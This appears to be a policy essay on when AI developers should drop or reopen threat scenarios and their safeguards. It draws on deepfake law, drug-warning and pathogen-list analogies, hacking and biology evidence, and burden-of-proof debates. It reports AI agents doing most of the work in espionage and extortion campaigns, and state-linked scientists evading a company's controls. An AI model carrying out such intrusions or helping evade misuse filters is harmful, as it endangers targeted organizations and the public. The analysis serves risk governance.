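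Narrowing a law is preferable to repealing it because restoring a repealed law is slow. A legislature has to pass it again, and courts may suspend it again. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told Ashley Belanger of *Ars Technica* that the Supreme Court has suggested governments might be able to regulate deepfakes that mislead people about how to vote. The counts of 2024 deepfakes also provide the weakest evidence about false voting instructions, so a law limited to those would address a danger that remains plausible without restricting political satire.

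### Warnings that make people doubt real footage

In the Hawaii case, Judge Shanlyn Park wrote that the state hadn't shown its law would be more effective than educating voters, The Washington Times reports. But even teaching people to be wary of deepfakes may have drawbacks.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about political deepfakes in two survey experiments published in 2022. The warnings didn't make people better at telling fake videos from real ones, but they did make people more likely to think real videos were fake. Suppose one in every thousand political clips people see is a deepfake, and a warning makes them reject an extra 1% of the real ones. They would then wrongly reject about ten real clips for every deepfake they could have caught. Such a warning does more good when deepfakes are common, so if the people who maintain the threat model conclude that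 deepfakes are rare, they have a reason to stop issuing it.

Newer experiments suggest that doubt about video has limits. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had watched it on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so people may react differently now. They also tested politicians' denials, not official warnings. Telling people that a specific clip is fake gives them less reason to doubt everything else.

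### How a drug lost its strongest warning

In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the stop-smoking pill varenicline after some users reported hostility, depression and suicidal thoughts. The FDA also required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to run a large trial to find out whether the drug caused the symptoms.

Either the manufacturer or the FDA can start a change to a drug's label. In 2014, before the trial had finished, Pfizer asked to remove the boxed warning, citing observational studies and pooled results from smaller trials. Most of the FDA's outside advisers preferred to wait.

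Robert Anthenelli and colleagues reported the trial in *The Lancet* in 2016. They randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of them with a psychiatric disorder, to varenicline, another drug, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Among people without a psychiatric disorder, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a psychiatric reaction serious enough to count, compared with 2.4% of those on the placebo. Among people with a disorder, the figures were 6.5% on varenicline and 4.9% on the placebo. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data were still consistent with up to 3.6 extra cases per 100 people.

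The FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning in December 2016, after ten of 19 advisers voted for removal. It could do so without proof that the drug carried no risk because the warning itself could lead to deaths by scaring smokers away from a drug that helped people quit. About a third of the people on varenicline had stopped smoking by the end of treatment, compared with one in eight on the placebo. The FDA kept an ordinary warning on the label, added the trial's results, and left the printed guide for patients in place.

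### How pathogens come off the control list

The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government, store them securely and let the FBI check their staff. A 2002 law requires the health and agriculture departments to review their lists at least every two years. For agents that threaten people, the health department considers how severe the effects would be, how easily the agent spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The reviews happen whether or not anyone requests them, which matters because the scientists most burdened by a rule may have little influence.

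In January 2025, the departments removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, from the security rules. Elk and bison around Yellowstone already carry one of them, and researchers had complained for years that the rules delayed vaccine research. The departments had proposed the change a year earlier and invited public comment. Scientists still need a permit to move the bacteria between states, and ordinary laboratory safety practices still apply.

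Laboratories can also ask the government to exempt a weakened strain by submitting data showing that it isn't a severe threat. If someone later restores the strain's virulence, the full rules apply again. In 2012, the departments removed several agents and created a stricter tier for the most dangerous ones, so a review can tighten some rules while loosening others.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

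AI models gain abilities every few months, so a company that waited seven years for a conclusive trial, as the FDA did with varenicline, would have strong evidence about a model that nobody used anymore. The 2016 varenicline trial still applies to the drug sold today because the molecule hasn't changed. Pathogens do evolve, and scientists can alter them, but a listed bacterium doesn't usually become much more dangerous between biennial reviews.

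AI companies also face people who want to cause harm, and those people can wait to try until a company removes a filter. The FDA doesn't have this problem when it removes a warning about psychiatric side effects. A company that has announced that it removed a filter can't assume that the number of attempts will stay as low as before.

The FDA could also watch for problems after it removed the boxed warning, because doctors report side effects and millions of people take the drug. Almost all attempts to misuse AI for weapons would be secret, so the first sign that removing a safeguard was a mistake might be an epidemic. That is a reason to demand stronger evidence before removing safeguards against catastrophes. It is more reasonable to remove a deepfake safeguard and see what happens, because each failure does limited damage and researchers can count the fakes.

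Despite these differences, an AI company could leave weaker measures in place, as both procedures do. It could also copy the fixed review date, though AI would need reviews much more often than every two years.

### An order of removal

Once the evidence justifies removing safeguards, the keeper should start with those that are burdensome and quick to restore, and remove last, if at all, those that impose little burden and would take years to rebuild.

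| Order | Safeguard | What it costs | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General warnings about deepfakes | Trust in real footage | Days |
| 2 | Broad filters on a model that runs on the company's servers | Refused scientific questions and extra computing | Minutes to days, if the company maintains the filter |
| 3 | Staff who review suspicious use | Salaries | Months |
| 4 | A law limited to false voting instructions | Little, if courts accept it | Years |
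| 5 | Channels for sharing information about threats with governments and outside researchers | Little | Years, because they depend on trust |

Controls against theft should be among the last safeguards removed, even though they cost more, because they guard against many scenarios and a company can't take back a stolen model. Companies should be equally cautious about removing safeguards from a model that people can download.

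The order applies only to safeguards that pass the other tests. The biology filter ranks high in the table, but on the illustrative figures above it would stay because a mistake would do so much harm. A filter against election satire could be removed much sooner.

A company can also keep a filter running but have it flag requests for review instead of blocking them. Scientists would then get their answers, and staff would see whether dangerous requests increased and could turn the blocking back on within minutes. The company would still pay for the computing, and a dangerous answer might get through before anyone read the flag. So this option suits a scenario in which harm builds up over many attempts, such as fraud or election fakes, better than one in which a single answer could be enough to cause serious harm.

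## Setting the evidence that would reopen a scenario

A company that stops blocking certain requests because a scenario did badly in tests needs a reopening trigger to help it decide when to block them again. The trigger only starts a full review, so it can rely on weaker evidence than a decision to bring back a safeguard.

### What a good trigger looks like

Suppose the bank has let its two listeners go. A better trigger for reopening the voice cloning scenario would be a cloning program on sale that gets past the bank's voice check in more than one attempt in a hundred than voice cloning becoming "a serious concern", which two managers could debate for a year. Staff can observe whether a program passes the check, and the scenario failed because clones could not do so. The bank also has to assign someone to test for this, such as a fraud desk employee who tries each new program in the week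 it goes on sale.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI companies' thresholds for hacking and found many of them only weakly connected to evidence. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", and a reader can't tell from either phrase how close a model is to the threshold. The paper argues for quantitative thresholds so that people can see a model approaching them.

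A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If an ability doubles every d months, and the keeper needs t months to review the scenario and restore its safeguards, then

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(t ÷ d).

Suppose the keeper thinks AI would become dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and needs eight months to prepare. The trigger for reopening the scenario should then be the task length AI can handle eight months before it reaches 40 hours, which depends on how quickly that length doubles. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. The first estimate puts the trigger at 20 hours and the second at about 12. The next two models the institute reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above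 both trends, so even 12 hours might be too late. The longest task in the institute's test suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a keeper who relied on that suite could barely have told when AI reached the trigger.

### How reassuring results about hacking went out of date

In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups that it had investigated with Microsoft. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says the groups mostly looked up public information, translated documents and got help with basic code. The company concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. Virtualization Review (2024) reported that Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use AI in "particularly novel or unique" ways. Eleven months later, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) similarly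 found that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had become more productive by using its chatbot Gemini but had not developed new capabilities.

A keeper who read those reports could reasonably have moved AI-assisted hacking to a watch list. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others kept it in their frameworks, so no major developer had to rely on a trigger to reopen it. Later events still show what such a trigger would have needed to detect.

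In 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in one month, according to an Anthropic investigation cited by Jackson and colleagues. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attempts to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic attributed the attempts to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions per target, although it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, down to lone individuals, now worked this way.

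Governments noticed the change in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organizations. The FBI said the campaigns it was warning about had begun by October at the latest, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

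The early reports may have been right about everything they covered, but they gave most weight to whether attackers were doing anything new. The British agency says none of the weaknesses now under attack is new. AI has made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Google wrote in January 2025 that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume", so a keeper could have tracked the scale of attacks instead. The table applies two possible triggers to the evidence that became public.

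| When | What became public | Trigger: attackers use AI in a new way | Trigger: AI does most of the work against ten or more organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | State groups use ChatGPT for research and basic code | No | No |
| January 2025 | Google finds gains in productivity | No | No |
| Summer 2025 | One criminal extorts 17 organizations | No | Yes |
| Early November 2025 | Google finds malicious software that consults a language model while it runs | Yes | No |
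| Mid-November 2025 | Anthropic reports the espionage campaign | Yes | Yes |

The scale trigger would have reopened the scenario about a year before the rise the British agency reported. The novelty trigger would have done so a few months later, on mixed evidence. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that Russian government-backed hackers had used one such program against Ukraine, but that another was experimental and could not yet break into a network. Three months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains. A keeper who cared only about novelty might have closed the review then, about seven months before the attacks increased.

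The right trigger is easy to pick in hindsight, but someone maintaining the scenario in 2024 could already have asked whether limited help would add up to serious harm if thousands of attackers got it. That question leads to a trigger based on scale.

The keeper would also have depended on companies to publish what they saw. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it two months later. It could see only what people did with Claude.

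### Test scores as triggers

Test scores are available sooner than evidence from incidents, often before a model's release, but a high score can be a false alarm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team of virologists on troubleshooting questions before the Active Site trial began, yet the trial found no clear benefit for novices. The trial was too small to prove that the scores were a false alarm, but nobody could have estimated the size of the danger from those scores.

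Righetti points out in the METR post that companies used to rely on such tests to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts. Now that models outperform experts on most of them, companies need other evidence. A high score is therefore a good reason to run a trial, but not to restore every safeguard at once.

Some tests made the opposite error with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and understated its abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Many of the tests that people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were so easy for both models that the gap hardly showed. Some testers had also used an early version that was weaker than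 the one Anthropic gave its partners. A keeper should therefore record which version of a model each score belongs to, and replace a test once the best models get nearly everything right.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and more searching finds more flaws. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Researchers could separate the model's ability from the extra spending by giving an older model the same code and budget.

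A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. But Anthropic had limited the model to selected organizations, so a quiet month was weak evidence about what attackers would do with it. The autumn attacks don't confirm the fears about Mythos either, because Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Mythos-class models through August, and the British agency blamed cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. A keeper waiting for one spectacular model would have missed the causes the agency identified.

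### Trials twice a year

A repeated trial is a better trigger than a test score because it measures whether people can do more with AI. But a rigorous trial can take many weeks, and companies have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti's twice-yearly trials would therefore run separately from releases and would show whether the quick tests can be trusted.

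Money is a smaller obstacle to running trials than it seems. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology questions. Such questions now become too easy for new models within months. Righetti considers the shortage of people who can organize a trial a more serious obstacle. Once a trial has its participants, adding another AI model is straightforward, and AI companies could share the cost. If a keeper needed constant evidence, researchers could recruit new participants all year and give them the latest models.

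Repetition also makes up for some of the weakness of a single trial. A trial like Active Site's has only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, but four such trials have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.64⁴) of detecting it at least once. If AI made no difference, the chance that at least one of the four would wrongly show a significant benefit is about 10%. Most keepers could accept that risk of a false alarm over two years, because the trigger only starts a review.

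Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that the safeguards are needed. Filters for weapons-related content probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for a worrying result must either delay its next model or run it unprotected while engineers build the filter. If it starts early, it can learn from customers which harmless scientific questions the filter blocks, and fix those mistakes before the filter becomes essential. The company may spend money on a filter it never needs. But having one ready lets it restore protection faster, which makes it safer to stop blocking requests in the meantime.

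### Five biology cases that nobody could settle

A real incident can be hard to interpret, even though it might seem to be the most convincing trigger for reopening a scenario. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also have supported biological weapons.

In one case, a platform serving dozens of researchers sent Claude a grant application for work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. A military institute was to carry out the work, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weakest models, but Anthropic judged their help limited and mostly clerical. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The stated aim was to understand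 how to weaken such viruses. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins and had largely medical aims, although one researcher told Claude to keep the agents' descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the first case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, was much more certain, calling the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

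The users' secrecy does little to settle the disagreement. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so a scientist there has to hide their location to use it, whether the work is for a vaccine or a weapon. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but a scientist might also write them to protect a discovery from rivals.

These cases bear on the scenario in which AI helps well-resourced experts, because the people involved were working scientists, some with state funding. Even proof of bad intent would not have justified reopening the scenario about novices. A keeper whose trigger was "the first known misuse of AI in biology" would have reopened the novice scenario by mistake. A more useful trigger for novices would be an investigation showing that someone without training had used AI to complete a step that untrained people usually fail. For experts, it would be a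 case in which the model supplied something the team could not have worked out in a reasonable time.

Anthropic itself concluded that the cases were evidence of state-linked scientists evading its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats". It also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If the company repeats that search with the same method, it can tell whether the worrying share is growing, which it can't learn from a list of its most notable cases.

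### Cheaper models and rising counts

A dangerous ability becomes harder to contain once people can download a model that has it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models of 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. When a closed model reaches a worrying level, the keeper of a retired scenario should therefore finish reviewing it within four months, before a downloadable model catches up.

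A drop in the cost of a successful attack should also reopen a scenario. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The cost per attempt can cause a false alarm, because a cheap attempt that always fails is of no use to an attacker. In the institute's longer simulated attacks, the DeepSeek model did not get as far as Opus 4.5.

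Governments can check for this kind of trigger before the danger arrives. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable within eleven days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model significantly below the latest frontier models. If it had found stronger capabilities, eleven days would have been very little time to prepare.

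The number of attacks is the most direct sign of harm, but it becomes known late and depends on who is counting. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 5 attacks with known or suspected AI use in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. The database describes these as counts of published reports, so some of the increase could come from companies and journalists looking harder. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers.

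The share of cases in which AI carried out part of the attack itself is more informative, because extra attention alone would not obviously change it. That share was zero in 2024, 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. It could still be misleading if reporters prefer stories about autonomous AI. A security company could provide a steadier measure by checking a random sample of the break-ins it investigates each quarter for signs of AI.

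### How many false alarms to accept

A keeper who watches many triggers will get false alarms even if each trigger is fairly reliable. Suppose the keeper checks five triggers every month, and each has a 5% chance of going off at each check when nothing is wrong. That makes 60 checks and about three false alarms a year. If the keeper waits until two triggers go off in the same month, false alarms fall to about one every four years.

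Waiting for a second trigger before reopening a scenario lowers the chance of catching a real danger by less than one might expect. If there are five triggers, and each has a 60% chance of going off in a month when the danger is real, the chance that at least one goes off that month is 99%, and the chance that at least two do is 91%. These figures assume that the triggers are independent. Scores on two sets of hacking questions usually rise together, so they should count as one trigger, while a test score and a random sample of break-ins can count as two.

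It is sensible to require two signals before reopening a scenario about election deepfakes, because a late review would do limited damage. One signal should be enough for biological weapons, since a missed epidemic would be far worse than three unnecessary reviews a year. The keeper should still record how each review ended. If a trigger has gone off six times and no review has found a problem, its threshold is probably too low.

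### Evidence in both directions

A list of triggers that can only raise an estimate would push every scenario back into the framework eventually. It would also be inconsistent. Suppose a keeper puts the chance that AI gives novices dangerous help at 10%, expects a 20% chance that the next trial will find a clear benefit, and would then raise the estimate to 30%. If the trial finds no benefit, the estimate has to fall to 5%, because

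0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The keeper should therefore write down both kinds of evidence before the results come in, along with news that is likely to excite people but shouldn't change the estimate much.

| Scenario | What should lower it further | What should raise it | What should change little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microtargeting by psychology | Messages based on years of browsing data still add less than one percentage point over the best single message | In a large randomized experiment, fitted messages beat the best single message by at least one point | More clicks or sales from matched ads |
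| Targeted voter suppression | A platform removes such ads at random, and turnout in the targeted group stays the same | Turnout is clearly higher among the people who no longer see the ads | A campaign boasts about its data |
| Election deepfakes in close local votes | Deceptive fakes stay rare after AI tools relax their rules, or voters who received one vote like similar people who didn't | Voters who received a late fake differ from similar people by enough to cover the winning margin | Spending on AI-made campaign ads rises |
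| AI help for novice biologists | A trial with current models is large enough to rule out a doubling of success | The AI group's success rate on the core tasks is 15 points higher, or far more novices assemble DNA correctly with newer models | A model beats experts on another set of written questions |

Someone still has to look for the evidence listed in each row. Active Site's promised repeat trial would cover the last row if it is big enough. For the suppression ads, a platform would have to agree to the experiment before the campaign begins, because nobody can assign voters at random after they have seen the ads.

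## Deciding who makes the decision and who has to prove what

When a review is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. A scenario is removed from the framework if the people who want to keep it must show that the danger is real, but it stays if the people who want to drop it must show that the danger is absent. Experts on AI policy have argued for years about who should bear this burden, but mostly in deciding whether to introduce new rules rather than when to withdraw old ones.

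### The case for evidence first

In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They and three others published a follow-up article in *Science* in 2025. One of the 20, Arvind Narayanan, gives fuller reasons with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

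Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophes caused by AI. Car insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model, so their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. For example, the highest quarter of the outbreak forecasts collected for the Active Site trial were at least 200 times the lowest quarter.

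Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A restriction can also backfire. Letting only a few companies have powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power in those companies. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not the worst forecasts are right.

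### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that insisting on evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers couldn't learn from it.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. Industries have also exploited the demand for proof. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

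Tobacco and ozone are persuasive examples partly because the danger turned out to be real. A list of warnings that came true can't show how often waiting is a mistake, because it leaves out the false alarms.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little has its own risks.

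Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution by separating substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules, like a requirement to print nutrition facts, govern how developers work, for example by making them run tests and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which cost less and produce the missing evidence. The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies".

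California's recent history shows how much that agreement leaves undecided. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that the state's approach had to be based on evidence and science. According to the California State Assembly, he then convened a group of experts, and a new bill, SB 53, aimed to implement their recommendations by focusing on transparency. Bommasani was a lead author of the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

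### Applying both arguments to removal

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence leaves room for doubt, as the table shows for three scenarios.

| Scenario | If its defenders must prove the danger | If its critics must prove there is little danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages fitted to each voter's psychology | Drop it | Drop it, because large experiments put the gain from fitting below one percentage point |
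| Deepfakes in close local votes | Drop it, because nobody has shown that one changed a result | Keep it, because the counts could have missed one |
| AI help for novice biologists | Drop it, because the laboratory trial found no clear benefit | Keep it, because the trial can't rule out a doubling of success |

The argument for requiring evidence first is in one way stronger when the decision is whether to remove a scenario. Before a rule exists, people can only guess what it will cost and whether it will work. Once a framework has covered a scenario for two years, they have test results and know what the coverage cost. It would also be inconsistent to add a scenario based on a classroom exercise and then require conclusive proof to remove it. But the argument about freedom is somewhat weaker here, because a company that filters its own chatbot isn't a government restricting its citizens.

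Calls for more research delayed action on tobacco, and defenders of a scenario can use the same argument to delay its removal, because no trial can rule out a very small effect. But a company that drops a scenario usually stops testing for it, so it may never find out if dropping it was a mistake. This is a better reason to continue the tests than to continue the safeguards.

Someone who wants to keep an expensive safeguard should have to show that it is still worth its cost. An inexpensive test should continue unless someone shows that it can no longer reveal anything useful. For catastrophic scenarios, the burden of proof should instead fall on those who want to remove a safeguard, as long as those who want to keep it have stated in advance how small an effect would count as negligible.

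It also helps to ask whether anyone could prove the claim at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an asteroid with a nuclear war. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observations are unlikely to settle whether that estimate is right. Whether a particular chatbot helps novices in a laboratory is like the asteroid question, because more evidence can settle it, so it is fair to ask one side to prove its answer. Whether someone will try to start an epidemic is more like the war question, and a keeper who requires either side to prove its answer has decided against that side in advance.

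### Who gains from the answer

At the bank that fears voice cloning, the two listeners know the suspicious calls better than anyone, but they will lose their jobs if the bank drops the scenario. Their manager will save $100,000 a year if it does, so neither the listeners nor the manager should decide alone, even if they are all honest.

AI developers are in the manager's position. When they drop a category, they save the cost of tests, refuse fewer customers and can release models sooner. They also hold most of the evidence, because they see how people use their products and decide what to publish. They fund or employ many of the people who might check them. Casper and colleagues cite research that found a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

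They also criticize the 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues on these grounds, saying that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had undisclosed business affiliations. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

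Researchers and campaigners can also have a stake in keeping a threat model. A laboratory may have a grant to study the threat, a campaign group may have raised money by warning about it, and a testing company may sell evaluations for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* examines the industry's incentives at length but has no comparable discussion of these. Reputation matters on both sides, since someone who has spent years calling a danger imminent or imaginary will find it hard to announce a change of mind.

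It is safer to ask what each person stands to gain from a particular decision than to assume it from their job. A developer may like a frightening scenario because it makes the product sound powerful, and a campaigner may want to drop a weak scenario that distracts from a stronger one.

### Four ways to protect the decision

**Outside reviewers** can check the evidence without having a budget at stake. But if the company chooses and pays them, wanting to be hired again may bias them. The company could reduce this problem by letting a regulator choose them from a list of qualified people, or by choosing them from the list by lottery. Reviewers also need to see the unpublished results, because a company that wants to drop a scenario will put its most reassuring evidence in the public version.

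**Panels of opposing experts** raise objections that like-minded reviewers would miss. A panel of five believers and five skeptics will probably split evenly on whether AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the differences in worldview to last, but they recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree work on a study together. Such collaborations are more promising for testing a single link in a threat model. Believers and skeptics could design the next trial with novice biologists together and agree on what result would change their minds. This takes time, so it suits the few scenarios with the most at stake.

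**Registering trials and thresholds in advance** takes little effort and prevents people from choosing the results that suit them. If AI doubles novices' odds of success, a company that runs two trials like Active Site's, each with a 36% chance of detecting the effect, has an 87% chance (1 − 0.36²) of getting at least one null result, which it could publish while withholding the other trial. Likewise, if AI makes no difference, a campaigner who makes 20 independent comparisons has about a 40% chance of finding at least one in which AI seems to give a significant benefit. A public list of trials, made before they start, would let readers notice when one is missing, but it wouldn't stop anyone from registering a test too weak to find anything.

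**Published dissent** takes the least work of the four. Someone who loses the argument explains in writing why they disagree and what they expect to happen. If a skeptic of the decision writes that novices' success rate will double with the next generation of models, the keeper can use that prediction as a trigger for reopening the decision, and later readers can see who was right. But employees may fear that dissenting will hurt their careers. California's law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. An employee who just thinks a category should have stayed for another year might not qualify. Companies that want honest dissent may need to let people write it anonymously.

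A small company doesn't have the resources to use all four measures for every entry. Advance registration and dissent require few resources, so it can use them every time. Outside review makes sense whenever a company wants to remove a safeguard against a catastrophe.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's Code of Practice calls on companies to define and document who is responsible for each part of risk management, and it lists oversight, ownership and assurance separately. It would be sensible for the scenario's owner to propose a change and for an executive who runs neither the product nor the safety team to approve it.

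### What the law requires when a framework changes

Three American states have passed laws for large AI developers, and all three contain nearly the same sentence about changes.

| Rules | What a company must do when it changes its framework | Outside check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | No audit | Since January 2026 |
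| New York's RAISE Act | The same | No audit, but a new state office can make rules | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Yearly independent audit | From January 1, 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Write a changelog saying how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the update | The AI Office | Voluntary |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't define a "material" change. It also limits the frameworks it covers to catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage because an AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without human supervision, or escapes control. A company that removed biological weapons from its framework would almost certainly have to explain the change, but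 one that removed persuasion, as OpenAI did before the law existed, might not, because persuasion isn't one of the listed risks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. It adds fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company can be fined for failing to publish a required document or for breaking its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

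Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the audit covers whether the company complied with the law, so an auditor could report that a company never published its reasons for dropping a scenario but wouldn't have to say whether those reasons were good.

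All three states let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. This will matter most in biology, where the details of a test can be dangerous. Readers may learn that a company dropped a scenario after "internal testing" and have no way to judge the tests. But the laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that cited a null result and hid a worrying one could be breaking the law, unless it had acted in good faith.

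The American laws require an explanation, but the EU's code comes closer to assigning a burden of proof. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write that companies will often need at least state-of-the-art safety measures unless a less advanced method can show that a risk is "conclusively ruled out". They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Companies don't have to sign the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

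Companies that do sign the code must always manage its four main risks, including harmful manipulation, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. But each company can choose an appropriate number of scenarios for each risk. A signatory could therefore replace the microtargeting scenario with one about persuasion by conversation, while keeping manipulation on its list. Companies also needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so it's important to record when a test result expires.

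### A one-page record

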